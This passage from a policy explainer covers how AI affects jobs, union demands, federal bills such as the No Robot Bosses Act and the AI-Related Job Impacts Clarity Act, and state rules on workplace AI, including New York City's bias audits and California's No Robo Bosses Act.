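If each programmer produces 30 percent more finished software and customers want no more than before, a company needs 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77 percent, of its programmers. If customers want 30 percent more software, the company needs all its programmers, and if they want 50 percent more, it has to hire. Cheaper software could create that demand, because many businesses have uses for programs they couldn't afford before.

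Less reassuringly, the researchers also found that downloads did not rise to match the extra releases, which may mean that demand isn't keeping up with supply. Downloads are an imperfect measure of demand, since much commercial software is made for one company's internal use and never appears in a public store. But if customers don't want the additional programs, employers will eventually have less reason to pay for them.

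Employers may also be slow to cut jobs after AI makes their staff more productive. Layoffs cost money and take knowledge out of the firm, and a manager who isn't sure that a tool will keep working has good reason to wait. Not replacing people who leave is cheaper and attracts less attention. That would affect young applicants first, and it wouldn't show up in layoff figures.

### What would separate AI from other causes

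The rival explanations for young workers' losses make different predictions.

| Cause | Where hiring should fall most | What should happen later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Teams whose tasks AI has taken over, soon after they adopt it | Losses grow as the tools improve |
| Interest rates | Companies that depend on loans or investors, whether or not their work is exposed | Hiring recovers when rates fall |
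| Earlier overhiring | Companies whose staff grew fastest in 2021 and 2022 | Hiring recovers once staffing returns to its earlier trend |

These predictions are hard to test well with public data. The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI but doesn't publish which employees stopped doing which tasks. Employers report each worker's earnings for unemployment insurance, but most states' records don't include the worker's occupation. Danish researchers could link individual workers' AI use to official pay records, while American researchers have had to infer AI use from job titles and job advertisements.

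Employers hold most of the missing information. The most useful records would show when each team received an AI tool, what tasks it used the tool for, and how much it produced, along with its hires, departures and canceled vacancies by age and occupation. The records would have to include contractors and overseas staff, because a company can move work abroad and credit the saving to AI. Researchers could then compare similar teams in the same company that received the tool at different times. If hiring fell in each team after it received the tool, the drop would be hard to blame on interest rates or past overhiring, because those would affect all the teams.

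A bill in Congress would require employers to report layoffs due to AI. These reports would be more informative than press releases if employers had to identify the work that AI took over. Unless the bill also covered vacancies that employers decide not to fill, the reports would leave out the people for whom the evidence of harm is currently strongest.

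## The letter to Congress and the federal rules unions want

Unions want several things from Congress, including better data on layoffs. On April 28, 2026, the day of Shuler's speech, 40 organizations sent members of Congress a letter urging them to "center workers" in federal AI legislation. Four groups led the effort: the Economic Policy Institute, which HR Dive describes as progressive; the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology arm; Workshop; and We Build Progress, the nonprofit where Sara Steffens works.

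The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and the charity Oxfam America had added their names by May 7, bringing the total to 42.

### Who signed

Seven of the original signatories were unions, representing teachers (AFT), state and local government staff (AFSCME), communications workers (CWA), service workers (SEIU), grocery and food workers (UFCW), California school employees and Hollywood writers (WGA West). The AFL-CIO also signed. Most of the others were civil rights, women's, consumer and worker advocacy groups, and AI policy organizations such as Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

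Many large unions are missing from the Economic Policy Institute's published list of signers. They include the auto workers, steelworkers, machinists, hotel and casino workers (UNITE HERE), actors (SAG-AFTRA), National Nurses United and Shuler's own union, the electrical workers. The Teamsters did not sign either.

All of these except the Teamsters had signed a 2025 letter in which the AFL-CIO and 29 labor organizations opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, from the AFL-CIO's transportation department (TTD), describes that letter. Only the teachers, AFSCME, SEIU and UFCW signed both letters under the same name. A missing signature doesn't show that a union disagreed with the 2026 letter, and the AFL-CIO's signature doesn't commit its affiliates to it.

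### What the groups argued

The groups begin by saying that employers have used algorithmic systems against workers for years, and that the spread of AI is "amplifying these risks". Like Shuler, they treat older software as part of the problem.

Their second complaint is that Congress has been slow. A bipartisan group of senators had published a roadmap for AI policy almost two years earlier, and the Senate still hadn't considered a comprehensive bill. The groups blamed the delay partly on the AI industry and its investors, who they said had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a year lobbying for a law to stop states from acting. They also asked a House Democratic commission on AI, formed in December 2025, to give priority to members who know about labor protections.

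The groups want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". The minimum wage works this way. Federal law sets it at $7.25 an hour, and a state can require more but can't let employers pay less. A similar AI law would protect workers in states that have done nothing and leave other states free to go further. The groups also worry that Congress would pass one law and not update it as the technology changed.

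The letter leaves most of the difficult choices open, though a short letter from 40 groups could hardly settle them all. It praises members who have introduced bills on civil rights, surveillance and labor data, but names none of the bills, so a senator who agreed with the letter still wouldn't know which to support. It doesn't define AI, so it's unclear whether a program that only counts idle minutes would be covered. It also takes no position on which agency would enforce the rules, whether workers could sue, or whether small businesses would be exempt. It never mentions unions or collective bargaining, which is more surprising given who led it.

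### The polling in the letter

As evidence of public support, the groups say that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favor "existing rules for AI security". Those figures come from a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security. The survey found that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Nine percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure.

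This is a better question than those in the AFL-CIO's own poll because it included a drawback. But it didn't mention employers or specify whether Congress or the states should make the rules. Someone who wanted a single national standard to replace every state law could have given the same answer as Shuler.

The letter's other pair of figures, 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans in favor of new regulations, is harder to trace. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports similar numbers from a March Vanderbilt University poll, but with support higher among Republicans. In that poll, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favored regulating technology companies as AI spreads. The letter's figures evidently come from another poll, though in both polls a modest majority of each party wants some regulation.

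### The Workers First principles

The AFL-CIO's October 2025 principles include much of the detail missing from the letter. SHRM, whose human resources members would have to apply such rules, describes the Workers First initiative as the labor movement's first comprehensive set of principles for AI at work. The eight principles fall into two groups.

Four of them concern how employers and governments treat their workers. The federation wants employers to negotiate with unions before they introduce AI, and wants limits on harmful uses, such as punishing workers for bathroom breaks or for not smiling enough. It wants employers to explain what their systems do and pay for the harm those systems cause. It also wants government agencies to stop buying AI that harms public employees, and to consult those employees' unions before adopting new tools.

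The other four principles cover training, research, creative work and civil rights. Unions would help run retraining programs, including apprenticeships, and have a say in taxpayer-funded AI research. Companies would have to get consent and pay before training AI on a writer's or performer's work. The last principle would make discriminatory systems illegal and also covers election deepfakes, which have little to do with jobs.

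### One dismissal, step by step

To see how the principles would apply, suppose a warehouse's software records 70 idle minutes for a picker in one shift, ten more than the employer allows. This is the third time it has recorded her over the limit, so it prepares a dismissal notice. But her scanner had lost its connection for 25 of those minutes, and a supervisor had sent her to help a new colleague for another 15. She was idle for only 30 minutes and broke no rule.

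**Bargaining** would come first, before the employer installed the software. A union could ask for a higher limit, or for an agreement that idle time never leads to automatic discipline. In a warehouse without a union, nobody could negotiate for her unless the workers organized.

The employer would then **test** the system, both before putting it into use and afterward. For example, it could compare 200 past records of excessive idle time with connection logs and supervisors' notes. If 40 were caused by scanner failures, a fifth of the records would be wrong about the worker. The principles don't set an acceptable error rate or require an outsider to do the testing.

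**Notice** rules would require the employer to tell the picker what the scanner records and what happens after three long gaps. This could have saved her job, even though it sounds like the mildest of the demands. If she had known the software would count a lost connection against her, she could have reported it the same day.

**Consent** is harder to apply. The AFL-CIO wants workers to opt in to the collection of their data, but a warehouse also uses scans to keep track of its stock. A picker who refused to have her scans recorded couldn't do the job. The employer could ask separately for permission to use the scans for discipline. Even then, someone who needs the work may not feel free to say no, and the principles don't settle whether an employer could turn her away for refusing.

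**Human review** would put a manager between the software and the notice. A manager who saw only "70 minutes, third violation" would probably approve the notice quickly, much as participants in the hiring experiments mostly went along with biased advice. To review it properly, the manager would need the connection log, time to speak to the picker and the authority to cancel the notice. The AFL-CIO seems aware of this, since it asks for people to "meaningfully review decisions" and for explanations that are easy to understand.

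An **appeal** would help if the manager approved the dismissal anyway. The principles protect workers from retaliation for appealing, but do not specify who would hear the case, how quickly, or whether the picker would be paid in the meantime. At $800 a week, an eight-week wait without pay would cost her $6,400 even if she won.

**Liability** rules would determine who paid for the mistake. The AFL-CIO wants both AI companies and employers held responsible, with penalties large enough to change their behavior. In this case, the vendor wrote software that treats a dead scanner as an idle worker, and the employer set the limit and relied on the count. A law would have to divide the cost between them or let the picker recover all of it from either one.

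The example also shows how unusual these rights would be in the United States. Most private-sector employees there work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including a mistaken one. If a supervisor had miscounted the same 70 minutes, the picker would usually have no legal claim unless a union contract required a good reason for dismissal. The principles would therefore protect her better from a program's mistake than from a person's. Supporters could reply that software can repeat one mistake across thousands of workers. Still, such a law would need to define "automated decision" carefully, because employers would have a reason to argue that people made their decisions.

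### Who should make the rules

The largest dispute in Washington has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Suppose Congress required 30 days' notice before an employer started monitoring its staff, and one state required 60. Employers in that state would have to give 60 days' notice if the federal law were a floor, but only 30 if it were a ceiling.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use that year's budget bill to restrict state regulation of AI. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing rules on AI or "automated decision systems", according to the AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, which was sent to House members. The second term would have included hiring and dismissal software that isn't advanced AI. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to put pressure on states, according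 to the Economic Policy Institute. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump pursued the same goal in December 2025 with an executive order. It created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and directed agencies to look for ways to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order alone can't preempt state law, so the laws remained in force unless a court struck them down or the state repealed or changed them. Critics called the order "likely unconstitutional", according to HR Dive.

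In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass an AI framework that would override state laws that "impose undue burdens" on companies and rely on existing agencies and industry standards instead of a new regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that the framework left out workplace safety and discrimination protections related to AI. The framework did propose a ban on unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, which is close to what the AFL-CIO wants for performers.

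### The case for one national standard

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a compromise in June 2026. Their 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act includes new programs to forecast workforce changes, according to ENR. It would also preempt state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

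"Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," the two wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so one state's rules can affect everyone, and people in a state without rules may get no protection. They say AI will be governed either way, and the remaining choice is whether the country will have a clear national framework. A single standard would also be cheaper to follow. A company that hires in 30 states could otherwise need 30 versions of the same notice, and a small firm is less able to pay lawyers to write them.

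Unions reply that Congress has failed to pass meaningful rules, which is why their 2025 letter called the states "our last line of defense." A federal law that replaced state protections with weak ones would leave workers worse off in the states most active on AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which signed the April letter, objected that the Obernolte-Trahan draft left out civil rights, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). More than 200 lawmakers from both parties in 42 states also urged Congress to reject preemption. Industry groups objected to the draft too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

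The argument for uniformity is much stronger for companies that build AI than for employers that use it. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state. Employers already follow different state rules on minimum wages, sick leave and workplace safety, and a rule on who must sign a dismissal letter is no harder to follow. Companies that sell hiring software to employers nationwide fall between the two.

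Congress could therefore set one national standard for building and testing advanced models, and make federal workplace rules a minimum that states could exceed. That would meet much of Obernolte and Trahan's argument without overriding a state law on dismissals. A three-year limit is also less severe than the ten-year ban of 2025, though three years is a long time to wait for protection from a system that an employer could install tomorrow. Neither side's slogan specifies how strong the federal rules would be, and strict rules that states could not exceed could protect most workers better than a very weak minimum.

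### Reporting jobs lost to AI

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would make employers report layoffs due to AI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. Hawley said AI was "already replacing American workers" and cited a forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment, according to Sen. Warner's office (2025). Dario Amodei had given the same range six months earlier.

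Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to report four numbers to the Labor Department:

- people laid off mainly because AI had taken over their work
- people hired because of AI
- jobs left unfilled because AI had taken over the work
- people in retraining because of AI

The department would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end and estimate the net effect twice a year. It would also have to decide which large private companies should report.

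The third number partly measures the slow hiring that hurts young workers, but it covers only jobs that someone held during the previous quarter. If a bank laid off ten call center agents because of AI, didn't replace eight who resigned, and canceled plans to recruit 20 graduates into new posts, it would report the ten and the eight but not the 20. Employers would also report their industry, but not the ages or occupations of the people affected, so researchers couldn't use the reports to find out whether beginners were affected most.

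Employers would decide for themselves which layoffs were "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill doesn't define. The bill also sets no penalty for false reports. Companies would still have their current reasons to exaggerate or hide AI's role, although a quarterly figure reported to the government is harder to distort than a statement in a press release.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act takes a broader approach. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in December 2025, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, supports it. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). At a July hearing on the subject, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George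 Mason University, suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. That would probably reveal more about AI's effects than asking employers to explain their own layoffs.

### Robot bosses and spying bosses

Two bills come closest to what Shuler asked for at the Press Club. Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced one of them, the No Robot Bosses Act, in the House in December 2025. According to her office's summary, *No Robot Bosses Act of 2025*, the bill would bar employers from relying "exclusively" on an automated system for employment decisions and require them to disclose when and how they use one.

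The word "exclusively" leaves a loophole, since an employer whose managers approve every recommendation without reading it could say it doesn't rely on software alone. The disclosure requirement could matter more at first, because few workers in the AFL-CIO's poll had heard from their employers about AI monitoring.

Senators Ed Markey and Brian Schatz introduced a Senate version of the No Robot Bosses Act in June 2026. On the same day, they and Cory Booker introduced the Stop Spying Bosses Act, on workplace surveillance technology, and Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania sponsored its House companion, according to Markey's office in *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) endorsed both bills, saying that employers use such systems both to judge workers' performance and to interfere with their efforts to organize. The AFL-CIO also warns in its principles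 of surveillance that alerts managers when someone says "union".

Neither bill would settle who pays when an AI product causes harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat's draft from October 2026 would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. A dismissed picker might benefit more from a claim against her employer, which controls her job and back pay.

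### Help for people who lose their jobs

Other bills are based on the assumption that AI will displace some workers. In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, was promoting the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would tax large technology companies to pay for training, a stronger safety net and paid work that leads to a credential. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), published by Kelly's office, includes praise from Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union and Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters. The Teamsters had not signed the April letter, but O'Brien welcomed the bill for "putting working people at the table".

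In October Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed doubling unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). A trigger like this would work well in a recession but would do less for people displaced gradually, as in Goldman's main forecast, because the jobless rate might never jump.

Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December 2026.

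| Bill | Main purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports on jobs lost and gained through AI | In Senate committee since November 2025 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Better federal data and disclosure in mass layoffs | Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |
| No Robot Bosses Act | No employment decisions by software alone | In House committee since December 2025 and Senate committee since June 2026 |
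| Stop Spying Bosses Act | Rules on workplace surveillance | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Training and income support, paid for by technology companies | Introduced by September 2026 |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Longer unemployment benefits | Introduced in October 2026 |

Three bill-tracking pages, PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), LegiScan's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025) and LegiScan's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026), list no action on those two bills after their referral to committee. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires, so sponsors would have to introduce it again.

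### What Washington did pass

Congress did pass one major law with AI in mind that autumn, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which deals with construction permits. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 votes to 176, and Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

The permitting bill speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other projects, narrows environmental reviews and makes it harder for an administration to cancel a permit, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). Data centers benefit because a shortage of power is their biggest obstacle. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) reports that, in return,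 they must pay for their own grid connections instead of passing the cost to households. None of these provisions limits how employers use AI on their staff.

Blum reports that some unions welcomed the law, which could create many construction jobs. That fits Shuler's position on data centers. Opponents included the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) objects that the bill would preempt some of the few powers that states, towns and tribes have over technology companies. This is a separate preemption dispute, about where and how companies build, and it wouldn't affect a state law on monitoring or dismissal.

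The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, doesn't fill the gap either. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. To carry it out, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Those promises concern how developers control their own systems. An auditor checking OpenAI's safety procedures would have no reason to look at how a warehouse counts workers' idle minutes, and Amazon isn't one of the six companies.

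### From a letter to a playbook

The four groups behind the April letter have since begun to cover what it left out in a series of policy briefs, which they call a pro-worker AI policy playbook. The first brief is about strengthening unemployment insurance and the wider safety net. The Economic Policy Institute published the second, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, on November 30.

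Poydock and Sanders argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that they need unions to turn this knowledge into protection. They point to limits on surveillance and safeguards against displacement that unions have already won in contracts. They want Congress to help spread such terms by passing the PRO Act, a long-standing labor bill that would fine employers for illegally retaliating against organizers and help new unions reach a first contract.

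Unlike the bills on software, this approach wouldn't require Congress to define AI or predict what it will be able to do in five years, because a union could renegotiate as the tools changed. But it would help only workers who managed to organize. Without a law, "you're doing it contract by contract, court by court," Weingarten told Bloomberg Government in April.

The PRO Act would also be harder to pass than a rule on human review. It would change the balance of power between unions and employers on every subject, not only AI, and business groups have fought it for years. The House passed it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not pass it either time.

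## What state laws and union contracts have achieved

While Congress debated these bills, states, cities and unions made their own rules. Some have been in force long enough to have a track record, so they are the best evidence of whether such rules work.

| Rule | What employers must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Audit hiring software for bias each year, publish the results and notify applicants | Enforceable since July 2023 |
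| California's warehouse quota law | Disclose quotas in writing and allow time for breaks | In force since January 2022 |
| New York State's layoff notice | Say whether automation contributed to a mass layoff | On the form since March 2025 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | Give notice of AI and avoid discriminatory uses | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act | Take reasonable care, assess risks and give notice | Postponed to June 2026, with a further delay proposed |
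| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Have a person corroborate discipline and dismissals based mainly on software | Signed in September 2026, starts in July 2027 |

### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor to check it for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results. The audit can detect bias that appears only across thousands of applications, which a manager reviewing one application couldn't see. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool and how to request a different selection process, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

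The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, though it might be breaking other laws.

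Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of company websites that took hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgment. If a software score counts for 40 percent of a decision and an interview for 60 percent, the law doesn't cover the software. A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool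 isn't covered or is ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

DLA Piper calls the question of coverage "highly fact-specific" and advises employers to work through it with lawyers. Employers can therefore fairly complain that the definitions are vague, though in New York the vagueness has also made it easier for them not to publish.

### What the audits contain

Most of the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, but 53 percent of the audits had at least one below it. Gerchick and colleagues also found that 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which could change the results considerably. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above hadn't given their sex. If all 50 were women the software rejected, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio would be about 0.53. If they were all women it advanced, the ratio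 would be 1.2.

The researchers applied the same calculation to the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share was 28 percent.

Some audits showed almost nothing about real hiring. The law allows auditors to use invented data when there are too few real applicants, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analysis. A person applying to JetBlue couldn't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

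Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned against biased hiring software. But the team published its data and code, so others can check the findings. Many of the weaknesses it found were legal, so full compliance wouldn't have fixed them.

### A law that waited for complaints

The city relied mostly on applicants to report violations. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the City Council that the department had received few complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

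Six months later, an audit by New York State's comptroller gave another reason for the lack of complaints. Auditors posing as complainants called the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

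Even a working hotline would miss most violations, because rejected applicants usually see only the rejection and have no reason to suspect that the employer should have notified them about hiring software.

The city agreed to fully adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better routing of complaints and more careful reviews. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, saying it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

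The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost about $547,000. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published, and the comptroller found that such actions had been rare.

Enforcement may now become tougher. Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. Levine's strategy for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated employment tools before the department contacts them.

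The city did little to make employers carry out bias audits in the law's first three years, so that period is weak evidence against audits in general. It is better evidence that enforcement shouldn't rely on complaints from people who can't see the violation.

### Warehouse quotas

California's quota law requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota and the possible discipline for missing it. Employers may not punish anyone for missing a quota that they didn't disclose, or one that leaves no time for rest breaks or the bathroom. Workers can also ask for 90 days of data on their own work speed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. Washington's took effect in July 2024, seven months after the worker in DuPont received a warning over idle time that included trips to the bathroom.

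In June 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. Amazon appealed, saying it has no fixed quotas, which it also told the Senate committee. The commissioner considered judging workers against their colleagues to be an undisclosed quota. The two sides disagree about what counts as a quota, but a worker in the slowest 5 percent could face discipline under either definition.

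The fine came to $100 per violation, and the total was less than two hours of Amazon's 2023 profit, which is a reason to doubt that penalties of this size would change a large employer's behavior by themselves. A public finding could still matter to Amazon, for example through its use in lawsuits or organizing campaigns.

The case shows that a state agency can inspect work paced by software and take action against the country's largest warehouse employer. It can't show whether the law prevented injuries, because the violations concerned disclosure. Amazon's injury rate also fell nationwide over the same period. A fair test would compare its warehouses in states with quota laws to those in other states, before and after the laws took effect.

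### New York's question about automation

New York State requires most employers with at least 50 full-time workers to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. In March 2025 its labor department began asking employers on the notice form whether technological innovation or automation had contributed to the layoff. If an employer says yes, the department asks it to name the technology, such as AI or robots.

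No employer is known to have answered yes to the question in its first year. But in the first 11 months of 2025, employers nationwide publicly attributed nearly 55,000 job cuts to AI, and some of those jobs were probably in New York.

Some of those employers may have cut staff only to pay for AI, and others may be more cautious on a government form than in an announcement to investors. The federal bill that would make employers report AI layoffs could have the same problem as New York's requirement, because it also lets employers decide whether AI caused a layoff.

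### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois added AI to its existing discrimination law. Since January 1, 2026, employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions, and may not use it in ways that discriminate, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects, so a worker doesn't have to prove that the employer intended them. A worker can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and may later go to court.

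This avoids one of New York City's problems, since the state already had an agency that investigates discrimination. The other problem remains, because a worker still needs some reason to suspect the software. Discrimination cases often take years, so 11 months is too soon to judge how well the law works.

Colorado tried to prevent discrimination through its 2024 AI Act, which would require employers to use "reasonable care" to protect applicants and workers from foreseeable discrimination by high-risk systems. Employers would also have to assess the risks and give notice before using such a system for a major decision such as hiring or dismissal. The state's attorney general would enforce the law, and workers could not sue under it.

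Colorado legislators moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and a state working group then drafted a bill to overhaul the law and delay it until January 2027, according to *Navigating the New Landscape* (2026). Companies had objected to the cost of the assessments and the breadth of the duties. "Reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard, but a small employer can't easily tell from it how much testing is enough. Colorado's experience so far is better evidence of how hard it is to put a broad AI law into force than of what such a law would do for workers.

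### California's veto

California's legislature passed its first No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, in September 2025, but the governor vetoed it. According to Ogletree Deakins, the bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and required them to notify employees and job applicants in writing when they used AI in employment decisions. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that it also would have barred employers from using such systems to punish people for unionizing or to infer their religion.

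Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's No Robo Bosses Act on October 13. He said he shared the concern of the bill's author, but that the bill would impose "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as quoted by HR Dive. He also said it failed to directly address misuse. *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, summarizes his argument that the bill was too broad, duplicated existing rules and could harm business.

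The first objection has some force. If a restaurant had to notify its staff about every program that suggested a shift, they might stop reading the notices, including the one about a program that could get them fired. The duplication argument is weaker, because California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions deal with discrimination. They had taken effect 12 days before the veto, and Akerman's *AI in Hiring* describes them as the most detailed yet. But a program that counted time lost to a broken scanner as idle time for all workers, whatever their race or sex, would be unfair without being discriminatory.

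The veto helps explain why Shuler named Newsom alongside Donald Trump at the Press Club. Earlier in 2026, she joined leaders of state labor federations at the California Capitol, where they said any candidate who wanted workers' support had to back AI guardrails. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* cites the vetoed bill as an example of what they wanted.

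### The second attempt

Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 7, returned in 2026 with SB 947. The Senate passed it before an end-of-May deadline, according to Marr's *Punching In* (2026). *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes the Senate version as also barring employers from using workers' personal information to "predict" what they would do. The legislature gave the bill final approval in late August, and Newsom signed it on September 30.

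The new law focuses on discipline and dismissal, and an employer's duties depend on how much it relies on software. An employer can't base these decisions on software alone. If it relies "primarily" on the software's output, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, peer reviews or the personnel file. The employer must also give the worker written notice that AI was the main basis, describe the data it used and name a person who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). A program that merely suggests a shift doesn't trigger the notice, so the law avoids much of Newsom's complaint about innocuous tools.

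These rules begin on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), so no worker had used them by December 2026.

SB 947 requires corroboration rather than just a signature, which matters because people in the hiring experiments often followed biased advice. But corroboration can mislead if the information behind it is flawed or incomplete. The warehouse picker whose scanner lost its connection could have two earlier warnings from the same software in her personnel file, which would seem to support the third. Her manager's evaluation and her colleagues' reviews might be fair without mentioning the scanner. A connection log would clear her, and she would have a better chance of getting someone to check it if the notice listed the minutes the software had counted.

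SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) argues that a person who merely checks the software's numbers may not be making a decision. It cites a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. The comparison is slightly unfair to SB 947, because the law requires someone to look every time software is the main basis for a decision, while a supervisor who can override a system may never look at it. Still, employers will have an incentive to say the software was only one factor, so much will depend on how the state interprets "primarily".

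### The rest of the California package

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists other workplace AI bills that Newsom signed on the same day. One bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, which puts one of Shuler's most repeated demands into law. Another bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains and nerves. A third keeps licensed health professionals, rather than AI, in charge of clinical decisions. A nurses' union sponsored that bill to address the same fear that Shuler raised in her story about medical staff overruled by protocols.

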